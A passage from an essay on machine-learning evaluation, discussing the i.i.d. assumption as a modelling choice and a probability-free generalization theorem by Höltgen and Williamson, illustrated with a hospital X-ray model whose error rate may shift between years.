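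If there are no true distributions, the no-shift assumption can't be a true statement about two of them, and it is more natural to see it as a modelling choice. Höltgen and Williamson don't want to abolish the usual framework. They say that all models are wrong in some way, and that one needs to know how a model is wrong to anticipate when it will fail. Langford makes a similar allowance for "almost IID" data, where an analysis that assumes i.i.d. data still gives the right intuitions.

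An evaluator who calls the i.i.d. assumption a modelling choice doesn't have to defend it as literally true, but still has to predict whether its error will matter. Suppose a hospital buys a model expecting 90% accuracy, because it treats next year's cases as if they came from the test distribution, and gets 85%. The error does no harm if the hospital needs only 80%, but it leads to a bad purchase if the hospital needs 88%. Which of these happens depends on facts about next year.

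Höltgen and Williamson prove a probability-free version of a standard theorem of learning theory for their finite populations of actual cases. Suppose we choose a given number of training cases from a finite list of labelled cases, leaving at least as many behind. If the set of possible models is not too flexible and the number chosen is large enough, then for the vast majority of possible choices, every model in the set has nearly the same error rate on the chosen cases as on the rest.

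In the simplest example, a single finished model misreads 2,000 of 20,000 X-rays. Of all the ways to split the X-rays into two equal halves, fewer than 2% give error rates that differ by more than one percentage point, and about two in a million give rates that differ by more than two points. These figures follow from counting alone, so they hold wherever the X-rays came from.

Now suppose one half contains last year's images, which formed the test set, and the other half contains next year's. The division by date is one of the possible divisions, and the number of those has about 6,000 digits. If the reader errs on 5% of last year's images and 15% of next year's, the division by date is one of the rare exceptions that the theorem allows. The evaluator can conclude that the two error rates are *probably* close only by treating the actual division as typical.

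Höltgen and Williamson note in a footnote that their proportions could be read as probabilities if every possible draw were given the same probability, which they call "a notion of exchangeability". An evaluator who splits a list of existing cases at random makes the draws equally probable, but if the cases are split by date, equal probability is an assumption about the world.

For one finished model, the evaluator can make a somewhat weaker assumption, because next year's patients may differ from last year's in any way that does not affect how often the model errs. Since next year's patients are a finite population, "the true error rate" refers to a definite number, the share of their X-rays that the model will get wrong. The hospital can find that number by confirming the diagnoses.
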